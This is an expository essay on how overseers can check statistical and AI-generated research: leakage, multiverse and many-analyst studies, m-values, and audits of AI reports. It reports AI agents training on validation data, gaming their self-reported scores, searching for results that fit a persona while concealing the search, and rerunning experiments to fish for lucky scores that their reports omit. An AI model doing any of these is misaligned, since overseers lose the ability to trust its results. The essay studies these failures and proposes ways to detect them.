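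The false improvements did little harm in this experiment. Accepting the best-looking change in each round raised accuracy by 7.04 points, and Sun and colleagues' more careful method raised it by 7.02. A Bonferroni correction also let through no false improvements, but it divided its error allowance evenly over 1,600 possible comparisons and gained only 2.35 points. Sun and colleagues' method allows more error in the early rounds, when there are large improvements to find, and this probably explains most of its advantage over Bonferroni. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much it helped to account for the agent's learning.

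### How much harm reuse does in practice

Machine learning researchers have reused the same benchmarks for years with less damage than the coin-toss example might suggest. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings from over one hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The same year, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two famous image benchmarks. Accuracy dropped, but models that had done better on the old images generally did better on the new ones.

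Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) suggest in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that successful strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves few ways to tailor them to the test cases. They had AI agents search for good models on eight datasets, sometimes for hundreds of rounds, and saw no overfitting when the agents received only scores. They then compressed each strategy into a note of at most 32 tokens and gave it to a new agent that had only the training data. At 38 of 41 points in the searches, the new agent came within 5% of the original score or beat it.

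They also tried telling agents only whether each model beat the previous best. With 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, about 14 million possible histories lead to the seventh. The margin depends on the logarithm of the number of possible histories, so with 5,000 test cases it grows only from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the last.

The agents behaved very differently when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. Some trained directly on those examples. At 38 of 102 points, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. New agents working from a short note couldn't match the original score at any of those 38 points, and also failed at 6 of the other 64. An overseer who doubts a score can therefore ask for a short note on the method and have someone else follow it without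 access to the test data.

*AIRA_2* (2026) cites an experiment by Toledo and colleagues in which agents would have won medals in machine learning competitions 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they had chosen their final entries by test score instead of validation score. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap to agents gaming their self-reported scores and to reuse of the validation data. Part of the gap would exist anyway, because choosing by test score also favors entries that did well on the test by luck.

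### When the answers leak

Leakage occurs when information about the test answers reaches the model or analyst before the test. It is often harder to notice than reuse because the analyst may believe the holdout is untouched. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews from 17 fields that had found leakage in 294 papers in total. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields at its last update in May 2024. These are counts of known cases, not an error rate, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that reported problems.

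They distinguish eight types of leakage. Four come from failing to separate training and test data, for example by having no test set, leaving copies of the same case in both, or using all the data to choose which measurements to include. The fifth is using a measurement that reveals the answer, as when one study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. The remaining three arise when the test cases differ from those the claim is about. The training data may include events later than the ones being predicted, or other images of the patients in the test set, or the test may leave out difficult cases.

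Kapoor and Narayanan also examined research on predicting civil wars, where complex machine learning models seemed to far outperform logistic regression, a much older statistical method. They found errors in four of the 12 papers that had complete code and data, and only those four claimed a large advantage for the complex models. Three had filled in missing values incorrectly. In one of these, the researchers filled the gaps in the training and test data together, so that each influenced the other. The fourth paper used measurements that stood in for the outcome.

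After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case, here a war, above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. According to Princeton University's page, nobody could have caught these errors just by reading the papers.

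Even a clean test can have too few cases to measure a model's performance precisely. Another of the 12 papers reported an AUC of 0.85, but its test data contained only 11 outbreaks of civil war. Kapoor and Narayanan put the plausible range for the AUC at 0.66 to 0.95 and found that the model had no significant advantage over simpler ones.

One proposal is for researchers to answer 21 questions about possible leakage when they publish a model, but an overseer would still need the code and data to verify the answers. With an AI agent, it may be easier to set a trap. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) proposes secretly corrupting a known share of the test labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model that has learned the task perfectly will score 90%, so a score well above that suggests that the agent has seen the test labels. A score below 90% doesn't prove that the agent was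 honest, since a weak model could also have cheated.

### Two hidden patterns in medical images

When COVID-19 spread in 2020, many teams trained networks to detect it in chest X-rays, often with excellent results on held-out images. In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee showed that such networks relied heavily on clues to where an image came from. The training sets typically took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. The networks they trained had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from the same sources but roughly 0.7 on images from other hospitals. These networks used features such as the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray and the position of the patient's shoulders.

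A random holdout can't reveal that a network has learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. If every COVID-19 image comes from hospital A and every other image from hospital B, such a network will score 100% however carefully the developers separate training and test images, but it would do no better than chance at a third hospital.

Another pattern seemed at least as suspicious. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) reported that AI could recognise a patient's race in medical images, which radiologists can't do. The team published the full study in 2022, with Judy Gichoya of Emory University as first author. The networks predicted patients' self-reported race with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays. They still worked on datasets from other institutions, and on X-rays filtered so heavily that people could no longer tell they were X-rays. Predicting race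 from body mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and from the patients' diseases 0.61, so neither could explain the result.

The tests on outside datasets gave the strongest evidence of a difference between the two cases. The race signal still worked on images from other hospitals, while the COVID-19 signal mostly did not. Each hospital in the race study also had patients of several races, so recognising the hospital would not have been enough to predict race. The degraded images are weaker evidence that the race signal comes from the body, because a technical trace of how a hospital made or processed the image might also survive filtering.

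In 2024 William Lotter found that the technical settings used to take and process chest X-rays influenced the networks' predictions of race, partly because of biases in the original datasets. Adjusting for these settings also reduced diagnostic models' known tendency to miss disease in underserved groups. So a pattern can pass tests at several hospitals and still depend partly on practices the hospitals share. The same year, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues reported that diagnostic models use demographic information as a shortcut, and that models which encode less of it often treat groups more equally at new hospitals. Nobody has fully explained which features of an X-ray let the networks predict race.

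The early COVID-19 detectors did worse. In 2021, Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 studies of COVID-19 models for X-rays and CT scans and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Princeton University's list records leakage in 16 of those studies.

### Forecasts scored against real storms

A forecast has an advantage over any holdout because nobody can leak an outcome that hasn't happened yet. The US National Hurricane Center routinely compares its forecasts with the paths storms took, and anyone else can do the same. The center has used AI models since June 2025. In *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), the news agency AFP reports that three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and that the center ranks the model among its best tools.

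The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared the model with the center's official forecasts in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026). In the 2026 season up to September 6, the model had predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts, by up to 30% five days ahead, and their strength about equally well. Forecasters can use such a record to see how large the model's errors usually are and at which lead times it beats the alternatives.

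However, the number of forecasts overstates the amount of evidence. A model may make dozens of forecasts for one storm, and if it misjudges the winds steering that storm, many of them will be wrong together. The number of storms is a better guide, and a single season has few, especially by early September. A model with a good average can also perform poorly on unusual storms, which may be the ones that matter most.

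### Ideas waiting for a test

In much of science, the outcome is known only after someone does an experiment. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 agents running its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reported that in early October nobody yet knew what the system did. Finding the same genes side by side in newly sequenced bacteria would support the pattern, but laboratory work is needed to learn what the enzymes do.

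CNN also quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen and called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and Anthropic told *The New York Times* in September that it does not train Claude on users' conversations. Whether the two searches were independent affects the strength of the evidence as well as who gets credit. Two independent searches that find the same system make it more likely to be real, but a search that started from the other team's result adds much less. In either case, the agreement would not show what the system does.

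Agents can now produce such leads much faster than laboratories can test them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that AI has made hypotheses easy to produce, while testing remains slow and expensive except in fields like mathematics, where a computer can do much of the checking. Automated laboratories may help, but they are expensive, suit only some fields and can't make cells grow much faster. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 US and UK scientists for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026). About 41% said their stock of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. These are the scientists' own impressions, and Google and Google DeepMind, which sell or develop such tools, took part in the study.

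If a laboratory can test only 50 ideas a year, having 1,000 to choose from instead of 100 helps only if somebody can pick better ones. In one encouraging example, Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two, and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist agent chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of the agent's blocked the scarring.

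The comparison is very small. If two of the five drugs work, the agent chose both drugs in three of the ten possible pairs. So it would do this well 30% of the time even if it chose no better than Peltz. To judge the agent's skill, an overseer would need many such comparisons, including its unreported losses.

### When a successful prediction misleads

A prediction can be right for a reason that makes it dangerous to act on. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the hospital records because doctors sent those patients straight to intensive care, and a test on held-out patients from the same records would have confirmed it. A hospital that used the model to send asthmatic patients home would have denied them the treatment that lowered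 their risk.

Patterns can also stop working when people or institutions change. Google Flu Trends estimated flu cases from Google searches. David Lazer and colleagues reported in 2014 that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. They suspected that changes to the search engine had altered what people searched for. The original version had also picked up searches that were common in winter but unrelated to flu, so it did well in ordinary flu seasons and missed the off-season pandemic of 2009. Testing it on more normal winters would have made it look more reliable without revealing this weakness.

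Rare outcomes are hard to test because they require many trials. If a system runs m times without a failure, an overseer can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/m. To show that the rate is under 1 in 10,000, the overseer needs about 30,000 runs in realistic conditions without a failure. This may be feasible for a program that sorts X-rays, but not for a treatment whose effects take twenty years to appear, or for a claim that an AI system would never cause a catastrophe.

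When the outcome is too distant, researchers often measure something earlier that they expect to predict it. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these predicted sudden death. A large trial then compared two of the drugs with a placebo in patients whose heartbeats the drugs had already steadied. Over about ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. The two drugs that worked in Peltz's liver cells have passed an early test of this kind, but only trials in patients can show whether they help people with fibrosis.

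## Repeating the analysis with other defensible choices

An overseer can't always use new data to tell whether a pattern comes from the world or from the method of analysis. A replication normally repeats the original method on purpose, so a method that creates a pattern in one dataset may well create it in the next. The overseer can instead keep the data and change the method. The Bible code's critics changed one detail at a time in their study of variations. A multiverse analysis covers many defensible combinations of such details.

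### How a multiverse analysis works

Sara Steegen and colleagues described the method in 2016. The analyst lists every decision made between the raw data and the result, lists the options for each decision, and removes the options nobody could defend. A computer then runs the analysis with every remaining combination of options, each of which is called a specification. In 2020 Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson described the specification curve, which plots the estimates from lowest to highest above a chart of the options that produced each one.

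In an invented example, an analyst wants to know whether "grin" became more common in novels between the 1920s and the 1950s. The analyst has three decisions to make, each with two options, so there are eight possible specifications. The table sorts them by the resulting change in uses per 100,000 words.

| Change | Novels dated by | Words counted | Children's books |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | printing | "grin" only | dropped |
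| −0.1 | printing | all forms | dropped |
| 0.3 | printing | "grin" only | kept |
| 0.9 | printing | all forms | kept |
| 1.6 | first publication | "grin" only | dropped |
| 1.9 | first publication | "grin" only | kept |
| 2.4 | first publication | all forms | dropped |
| 2.8 | first publication | all forms | kept |

Six of the eight estimates are positive, but it is more useful to know that the four lowest all come from dating novels by their printing. Whether those four belong in the multiverse depends on the question. Simonsohn and colleagues accept a specification only if it is a sensible test of the question, is statistically valid and doesn't merely duplicate another. A 1950s reprint of Dickens doesn't show how people wrote in the 1950s, so a study of writing should leave out the four estimates based on printing dates. The remaining four all show an increase. For a study of what people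 were reading, the printing date is the better choice, and the increase largely disappears.

Because all eight specifications use the same novels, six positive results out of eight can't be treated like six heads in eight independent coin tosses. To find out how unusual the whole curve is, the analyst can shuffle the dates among the novels many times, rerun all eight specifications on each shuffled copy, and count how often the median estimate is at least as large as the median from the real data.

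In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had AI agents do this kind of work for ten published papers from a management journal. One agent listed the possible choices for each paper. A second rated each option as valid, questionable or invalid, and chose the significance test before anyone had seen an estimate. A third ran the specifications, and a fourth checked the code. The agents produced 1,755 estimates in all, at a median cost of $56 per paper.

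One of the papers studied a policy that took effect on a single date. All 216 estimates had the published direction, though the typical effect was only about half as large once the agents removed some questionable control variables. To test the estimates together, the agents pretended that the policy had started on each of 172 other dates and compared the real median with the medians from those false dates (p = 0.035). An earlier set of false dates had given p = 0.09. The reviewing agent had a good reason to change the dates, since the real policy change was contaminating many of the comparisons. But another model rejected the whole test as inadmissible, so even a test of many specifications can depend on debatable choices.

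### Many teams, one dataset

A multiverse contains only the options its creator thinks of. To include choices one person might miss, a many-analyst study gives several teams the same data and question and lets each team choose its own analysis. In the best-known example, a 2018 study by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams tested whether soccer referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence of bias and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds).

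Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The answers ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. The organisers classified the decisions each team had made, but this left about 95% of the variation unexplained.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses, not one. The data contained two kinds of immigration measure and six measures of support for policies ranging from pensions to housing. A country's total immigrant population could affect attitudes to pensions in one way, and a sudden rise in arrivals could affect attitudes to housing in another. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they wanted to imitate a common situation in social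 science, where researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than to find the best test. Both points can be right. Some of the teams' disagreement was about what the question meant, but someone who sees only one team's paper would still not know that another interpretation gives the opposite answer.

Organisers may also pick questions that invite disagreement. For the SCORE programme, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, therefore took a broader sample of 100 published claims, which 457 analysts reanalysed 504 times. Of these reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. All the reanalysts agreed with the original paper on only 34 of the 100 claims. With five reanalyses per claim, each with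 the same 74% chance of agreeing, all five would agree on about 22 claims, so some claims must have been more robust than others.

Nearly half of the claims from experiments held up in every reanalysis, compared with less than a third of those from observational studies, probably because experiments leave analysts fewer choices. Neither self-rated statistical skill nor sample size made a visible difference. Effects also tended to be smaller in the reanalyses, with a median of 0.35 standard deviations against 0.43 in the original papers. The original authors may have favoured choices that made their effects look large, or the reanalysts may have favoured choices that made them look small.

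The sample may make social science look better than it is, because it left out papers whose data were unavailable and papers that had failed a reproduction check. The reanalysts also knew the original method, which could have pushed their choices towards it or away from it. With only about five analysts per claim, we can't tell how wide the full range of results would be. Larger projects take a lot of work, about 27 years' worth for a finance project with 164 teams.

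### Steering AI analysts

AI agents make it practical to repeat such studies thousands of times, and researchers can change an agent's instructions to see how the results respond. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) did this with three datasets in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. The first was the soccer data. The second came from a randomised trial by the research organisation METR, which the agents used to test whether AI assistance made programmers slower. The third was a long-running survey of American voters, which the agents used to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology.

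Bertran and colleagues specified the quantity to estimate for each dataset, so the agents could not disagree simply by answering different questions in the way Engzell describes. The agents still chose how to clean the data, what to adjust for and which statistical model to fit. They ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. Each agent received one of five prompts, or personas. The first was neutral, the second called the hypothesis probably false, and the third expressed confidence that it was true. The fourth asked for an exhaustive search for the strongest defensible evidence in its favour. The fifth asked for the same thing more forcefully and told the agent not to mention this in its report.

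Another model then read the full transcript of every run, including code and intermediate output, to check for serious faults such as invented results or estimates of the wrong quantity. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. The audit was most useful against deliberate searching. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs with each of the first three personas, but 53% with the fourth and 57% with the fifth.

Even so, agents could reach opposite conclusions from the same data and still pass the audit. Analyses supported the hypothesis more often under the fifth persona than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points for the voter survey and 66 for the programming trial. The audit narrowed these gaps but did not close them. It also had an advantage over ordinary journal review, because journal reviewers usually see only the finished report. A user whose run fails such an audit can start another run.

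Telling an agent to expect a result had a modest effect compared with telling it to search for one. These agents ran on models from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

The same approach can also test a published analysis. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the soccer study and let them fill in the choices the team had not documented. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original figure, so the undocumented choices mattered little in this case, and an overseer could concentrate on the documented ones. If the estimates had varied widely, the overseer would have known to ask the team for more detail.

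### How a belief becomes a result

An agent may search for support for a belief without being explicitly told to. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), the prompts stated a belief and then told the agent to analyse the data rigorously. The study covered four disputed questions: the effects of immigration on support for the welfare state, coffee on health, social media on teenagers' mental health, and the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body weight. For each question, the team wrote two opposing personas and ran 20 agents with each, for a total of 160 agents. Every agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, then picked one of its 100 results to report.

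On the immigration question, agents with a pro-immigration persona tended to report that immigration increases support for welfare, and agents with an anti-immigration persona that it reduces support. Their average estimates differed by 0.020, or two percentage points of support for each percentage point added to a country's immigrant share. Among 42 human teams that had analysed the same survey and whose views on immigration were known, the gap was 0.028. Opposing personas also produced different results on the other three questions.

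Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two groups of agents still disagreed in the expected direction, by 0.008, or two-fifths of the gap on the real data. This disagreement can only have come from chance patterns that suited one side or the other, and an agent with 100 specifications to choose from can usually find a few such patterns.

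Because the agents logged all their work, the team could also see when the bias entered. In the first round, the two sides got nearly the same average results. The gap grew over the next nine rounds as the agents saw their results and decided what to try next. It grew again when each agent picked its final result. The team calls these two stages exploration and selection, and both contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

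One example from the logs shows how exploration works. Two agents with opposite personas found similar, slightly negative effects of immigration. The anti-immigration agent treated them as evidence. The pro-immigration agent suspected that they reflected other differences between countries, and decided to compare each country only with itself over time. That is a perfectly respectable adjustment. (Across all the agents' specifications it actually made a positive result less likely, so a biased search need not succeed at every step.)

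Bertran and colleagues found only a modest effect of expectations, and the design of the experiments may explain part of why their result differs from Miao and colleagues'. Miao and colleagues had their agents fit 100 specifications and reminded them of their perspective before every round. In ordinary use, a user who mentions a belief once and asks for a single analysis would probably see less bias. However, the agents still disagreed when Miao's team fixed the measures of immigration and support in advance, so the disagreement did not depend on freedom to redefine the question.

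Most reports passed review. An AI reviewer from a different company passed 137 of the 160 (86%), and the results above come only from those. Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics each checked a random sample of 40 reports for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy, and at least two of the three passed 31 of the 40 (78%). The AI and human reviewers saw only a summary of the specification the agent had chosen, not the other 99. Another agent had repaired statistical errors before the review, so the pass rates don't describe the agents' unaided work.

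The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports, while a reviewer who passed everything would have agreed on 31. The AI's verdicts are poor evidence that it could identify the reports the experts would reject, and the experts often disagreed with one another. Whether or not a few of the passing reports were flawed, reviewers could not tell from a summary of a single analysis whether it had been selected from several.

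### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose comparing a reported result with the results of other defensible analyses of the same data. Let D be the data, A an analysis drawn at random from a collection Π of defensible ones, and T(D, A) the result of applying A to D. The m-value ("m" for multiverse) of a reported result t₀ is

m(t₀; Π) = 2 × min{ Pr[T(D, A) ≤ t₀], Pr[T(D, A) ≥ t₀] }.

To compute m, the analyst finds the share of analyses with results at or below the reported one and the share with results at or above it, then doubles the smaller share. If 3 of 200 analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, and the rest are lower, m = 2 × 3/200 = 0.03. The doubling follows the convention for two-sided p-values, so that unusually high and unusually low results both count.

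For a p-value, the analysis is fixed and the data vary, while for an m-value the data are fixed and the analysis varies. A result can therefore have both a tiny p-value, meaning that random variation in the data is an unlikely explanation if the analysis is sound, and a tiny m-value, meaning that few other analyses give anything like it. A result with a small p-value and a large m-value is statistically significant and typical of what other analyses give.

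To estimate m-values for the immigration question, Miao and colleagues used a procedure they call an Agentic Bootstrap. They ran 20 agents with each of the two opposing personas and another 20 with a neutral one. At 100 specifications per agent, this gave about 6,000, of which 4,392 passed an AI review. Of the estimates, 71% were negative and the rest positive. The middle 95% of Z values (the estimate divided by its standard error) ran from −5.3 to 2.9. A Z beyond about ±2 is conventionally significant, so an analyst could have reported either a highly significant negative effect or a significant positive one.

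One human team with anti-immigration views had reported Z = −12.2, which on the usual assumptions gives a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻³⁴. Its m-value was 0.03, which by the formula means that about 1.5% of the 4,392 specifications, or roughly 66, gave a Z at least that low. The p-value makes the effect look almost certain, even though very few of the agents' analyses found one that strong.

The choice of immigration measure affected the results most. Specifications that used the total number of immigrants tended to give negative results, while those that used yearly flows tended to give positive ones, which supports Engzell's complaint that the human teams were testing different hypotheses. Agents with the pro-immigration persona used flows more often. A classifier given only a description of the choices could predict whether a result would be positive with an AUC of 0.92. That figure may be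 too high, since near-copies from one agent's run could appear in both the training and test data.

A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so the whole reference set cost about $100. The same set can be used to check every claim on the same question, and Miao and colleagues used it to check 897 results from the 42 human teams. If these results had been random draws from the agents' collection, 5% would have had m-values below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents.

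Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting, but it may also reflect differences in method. About a fifth of the human results came from types of model the agents never used, and the agents' work had gone through a step that corrected faulty standard errors. Any human teams that used standard errors that were too small would have extreme Z values even if they reported the first analysis they tried. An m-value can show that a result is unusual, but finding the cause requires further investigation.

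### When the majority is wrong

If most defensible-looking analyses share a mistake, a wrong result will look typical. Consider the hospital records in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. Suppose 99 analysts ignore the difference in treatment and find that asthma lowers the risk of death, while one compares only patients who received the same level of care and finds that asthma raises it. The one analysis that accounts for treatment has an m-value of 2 × 1/100 = 0.02, so it looks suspicious, while most of the other 99 look unremarkable.

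Gao and Xiao found a real case in which many specifications agreed on a doubtful result. One of their ten papers estimated the effect of an action on a later outcome. Of 192 valid specifications, 91 (47%) gave a significant effect in the published direction, which was one of the better results among the ten. The agents then ran a placebo test, applying the same specifications to a period before the action could have had any effect. Ninety of the 91 failed because they showed an "effect" there too. A different design, which compared each unit only with itself, did well on the placebo test and estimated an effect close to zero. Counting specifications could not have revealed this problem, which the placebo test would have caught even with a single specification.

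Experts and models disagree about which analyses are invalid, which makes it hard to remove those analyses first. Another of the ten papers used random assignment. Gao and Xiao's agents chose a significance test based on redrawing that assignment, and none of the 180 specifications passed it. A second company's model repeated the exercise but preferred the paper's own test, and 38% of its specifications supported the published conclusion. Both tests have respectable defenders. The difference between 0% and 38% came from one decision about which test was valid. The share of supporting specifications depends on that decision, so it can't show which test is right.

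Near-duplicates also distort the count. Suppose 2 of 100 analyses are as extreme as a reported result, which gives m = 0.04. Replacing each of those two with ten trivial variants makes 118 analyses, 20 of them extreme, and raises m to 0.34 without adding any new information. Agents that fit 100 specifications in a row are likely to produce many near-duplicates. Miao and colleagues resample whole runs to account for this in the sampling error of an m-value, but the m-value itself still counts every specification equally.

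For these reasons, an overseer should not treat m < 0.05 as a verdict. It is more useful to find the choice that makes the reported result unusual and then ask whether that choice is right. In one of Gao and Xiao's papers, the conclusion survived in 58% of specifications that used the published definition of the outcome, but in only 2% of those that used an alternative. Anyone who wants to rely on that conclusion has to defend the definition, which a subject expert can discuss without following the statistics. Authors often fail to flag such choices. In five of the ten papers, Gao and Xiao found an explicit reassurance about the analysis that the paper's own data did not support. (They had not drawn all ten papers at random, so this is not an estimate for the whole journal.)

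### Choices missing from the list

The reference collection also depends on which agents produced it. Miao and colleagues rebuilt theirs with a different company's model and got a very similar ranking of the human results, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two rankings. The two versions also agreed on 93% of the decisions about whether m was below 0.05, but this is weaker evidence because a version that flagged nothing would have agreed on 86.5%.

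Other comparisons are less reassuring. Before turning to published papers, Gao and Xiao had 150 Claude agents test six hypotheses about the stock market, in a study modelled on the finance project with 164 human teams. All 150 agents fitted a trend line by the same basic method, while 58% of the human teams had calculated relative changes instead. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged trend lines. Agents running the same model also tended to make the same choices. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet chose one statistic, and every agent running Claude Opus chose another. A large set of analyses from one model can therefore cover a narrow range of methods, and an unusual human result may simply come from a method that the model never tries.

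In one of the ten papers, Gao and Xiao's agents noticed that the groups being compared were already drifting apart before the event under study, at a rate that could account for most of the published effect. The agents adjusted for the drift in every specification, and 10% of the specifications supported the paper's conclusion. The second company's model never proposed the adjustment, and 46% of its specifications supported the conclusion. In every case Gao and Xiao saw where one list lacked such a choice, that list made the paper look more robust than the other list did.

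*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) tries to find such choices without starting from a list. Its system uses language models to extract every decision from the code and written report of each finished analysis. It then groups decisions that do the same thing, and treats two options as alternatives if one analyst could not sensibly take both. A person settles doubtful cases and can trace each decision to the lines of code behind it.

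Balaji and colleagues applied this to 204 of Bertran and colleagues' AI analyses of the soccer data and 19 analyses by the original human teams. They found 317 decision points, though most came up in only a few analyses. Bertran and colleagues had used a fixed list of decisions to describe the same AI analyses, and 60% of the most common decision points were missing from it. Several of the missing ones came up in more than half of the analyses. A multiverse built from the fixed list would have held those choices constant without anyone noticing and understated how far the results could vary.

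From the reports alone, without the code, the system recovered about 64% of the AI analysts' decisions and 53% of the human teams'. Between 7% and 9% of decisions appeared in the code but nowhere in the report. An overseer who wants to know what an agent did should therefore ask for the code, preferably including the specifications the agent discarded.

The map itself could have come out differently. When Balaji and colleagues repeated the grouping step on identical input, the number of decision points ranged from 281 to 317. The common ones were stable, and all 40 that came up in more than ten analyses in one run of the system appeared again in another. The share of silent decisions was less stable, and in one comparison it roughly doubled when the team switched the model that read the code. Mapping the 223 analyses cost $804, or about $3.60 each, which is more than Miao and colleagues paid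 to have an agent produce an analysis.

Even a detailed list of the analysts' choices explains only part of their disagreement. Using 36 of the decision points, Balaji and colleagues could predict about 29% of the variation in whether an AI analyst judged the referees biased. The most influential choice was how to calculate standard errors, a technical step that few readers would think to question. Nobody had assigned these choices at random, so some of a choice's apparent influence may come from other choices that tended to accompany it.

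Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists of choices from several models. This should help when the models overlook different things, as they did with the drifting groups, but it can't recover a choice that every model misses because of correlated errors.

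## Human and AI reviewers, and why their agreement can mislead

Few overseers can rerun an analysis with hundreds of different choices, so most rely on reviewers who read the report and look for mistakes. If three reviewers would all miss the same mistakes, their finding nothing wrong is little better evidence than one reviewer finding nothing wrong, even though it seems much more reassuring. AI reviewers often miss the same mistakes as each other.

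### What a finished report leaves out

A reviewer who has only the report can check its arithmetic and derivations, compare the abstract with the results, and see whether the cited papers support the claims that cite them. The reviewer also needs the code to find out whether the program did what the methods section describes, and the logs to find out how many attempts came before the published one. The reviewers who passed most of the AI agents' conflicting analyses of immigration had seen one specification from each agent and not the other 99.

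An experiment by the research group Epoch AI shows how much the logs can matter. The group gave two AI models 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. When they struggled to make progress, both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. The logs show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

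On average, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true average, and a reader who sees only that run can't tell its high score from a real gain. Owen and Bye also found that both reports described their methods in detail without making clear that those methods had little effect or drew on existing work, but did not consider the reports directly untrue. A reviewer might therefore find no false sentence to object to.

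Reports can also mislead when an agent misreads its own experiment. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot study in which GPT-6 Astra capped the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. The agent then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Anyone who opened the logs would probably have seen the runs stopping at the limit.

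Such checks are still necessary with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

### Google's audit of evidence chains

One way to make reports easier to check is to attach evidence to each claim. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) presents a research agent that Google built to do this. Every claim must link to evidence that supports it. For example, a reported score must link to a line in an experiment log, and a description of a method must link to the code that ran. The agent stores the raw test results in a record it can't edit. Before it finishes a paper, it compares each claim with its source and tones down any that are overstated.

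Google also developed an audit that can check papers by other AI systems. It reruns a paper's code to see whether it reproduces the reported score, and inspects the code for cheating, such as reading the answer file. It also looks up every reference in scholarly databases and uses language models to compare the paper's description of its method with the code.

Meng and Pfister report results for 75 papers from five systems, including Google's own. In the other systems' papers, up to 21% of the references were to works that don't exist. Some papers described sophisticated algorithms, such as "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers", when the code contained a simple fixed procedure. Google's system invented no references, all its scores checked out, and its descriptions matched its code best.

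The 21% figure is easy to trust because anyone can look up a reference, though doing so shows only that the cited paper exists, not that it supports the claim. The ranking deserves more caution because Google tested its system for the same properties it had designed the system to have.

A more basic limitation is that evidence chains start from the claims in the report. If an agent reports the best of ten runs, the score correctly links to a real log entry. Rerunning the code will expose the problem only if the new score is noticeably worse. To find the other nine runs, an overseer has to start from the complete record of experiments and look for those the report doesn't mention.

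### Reviewers tested on known errors

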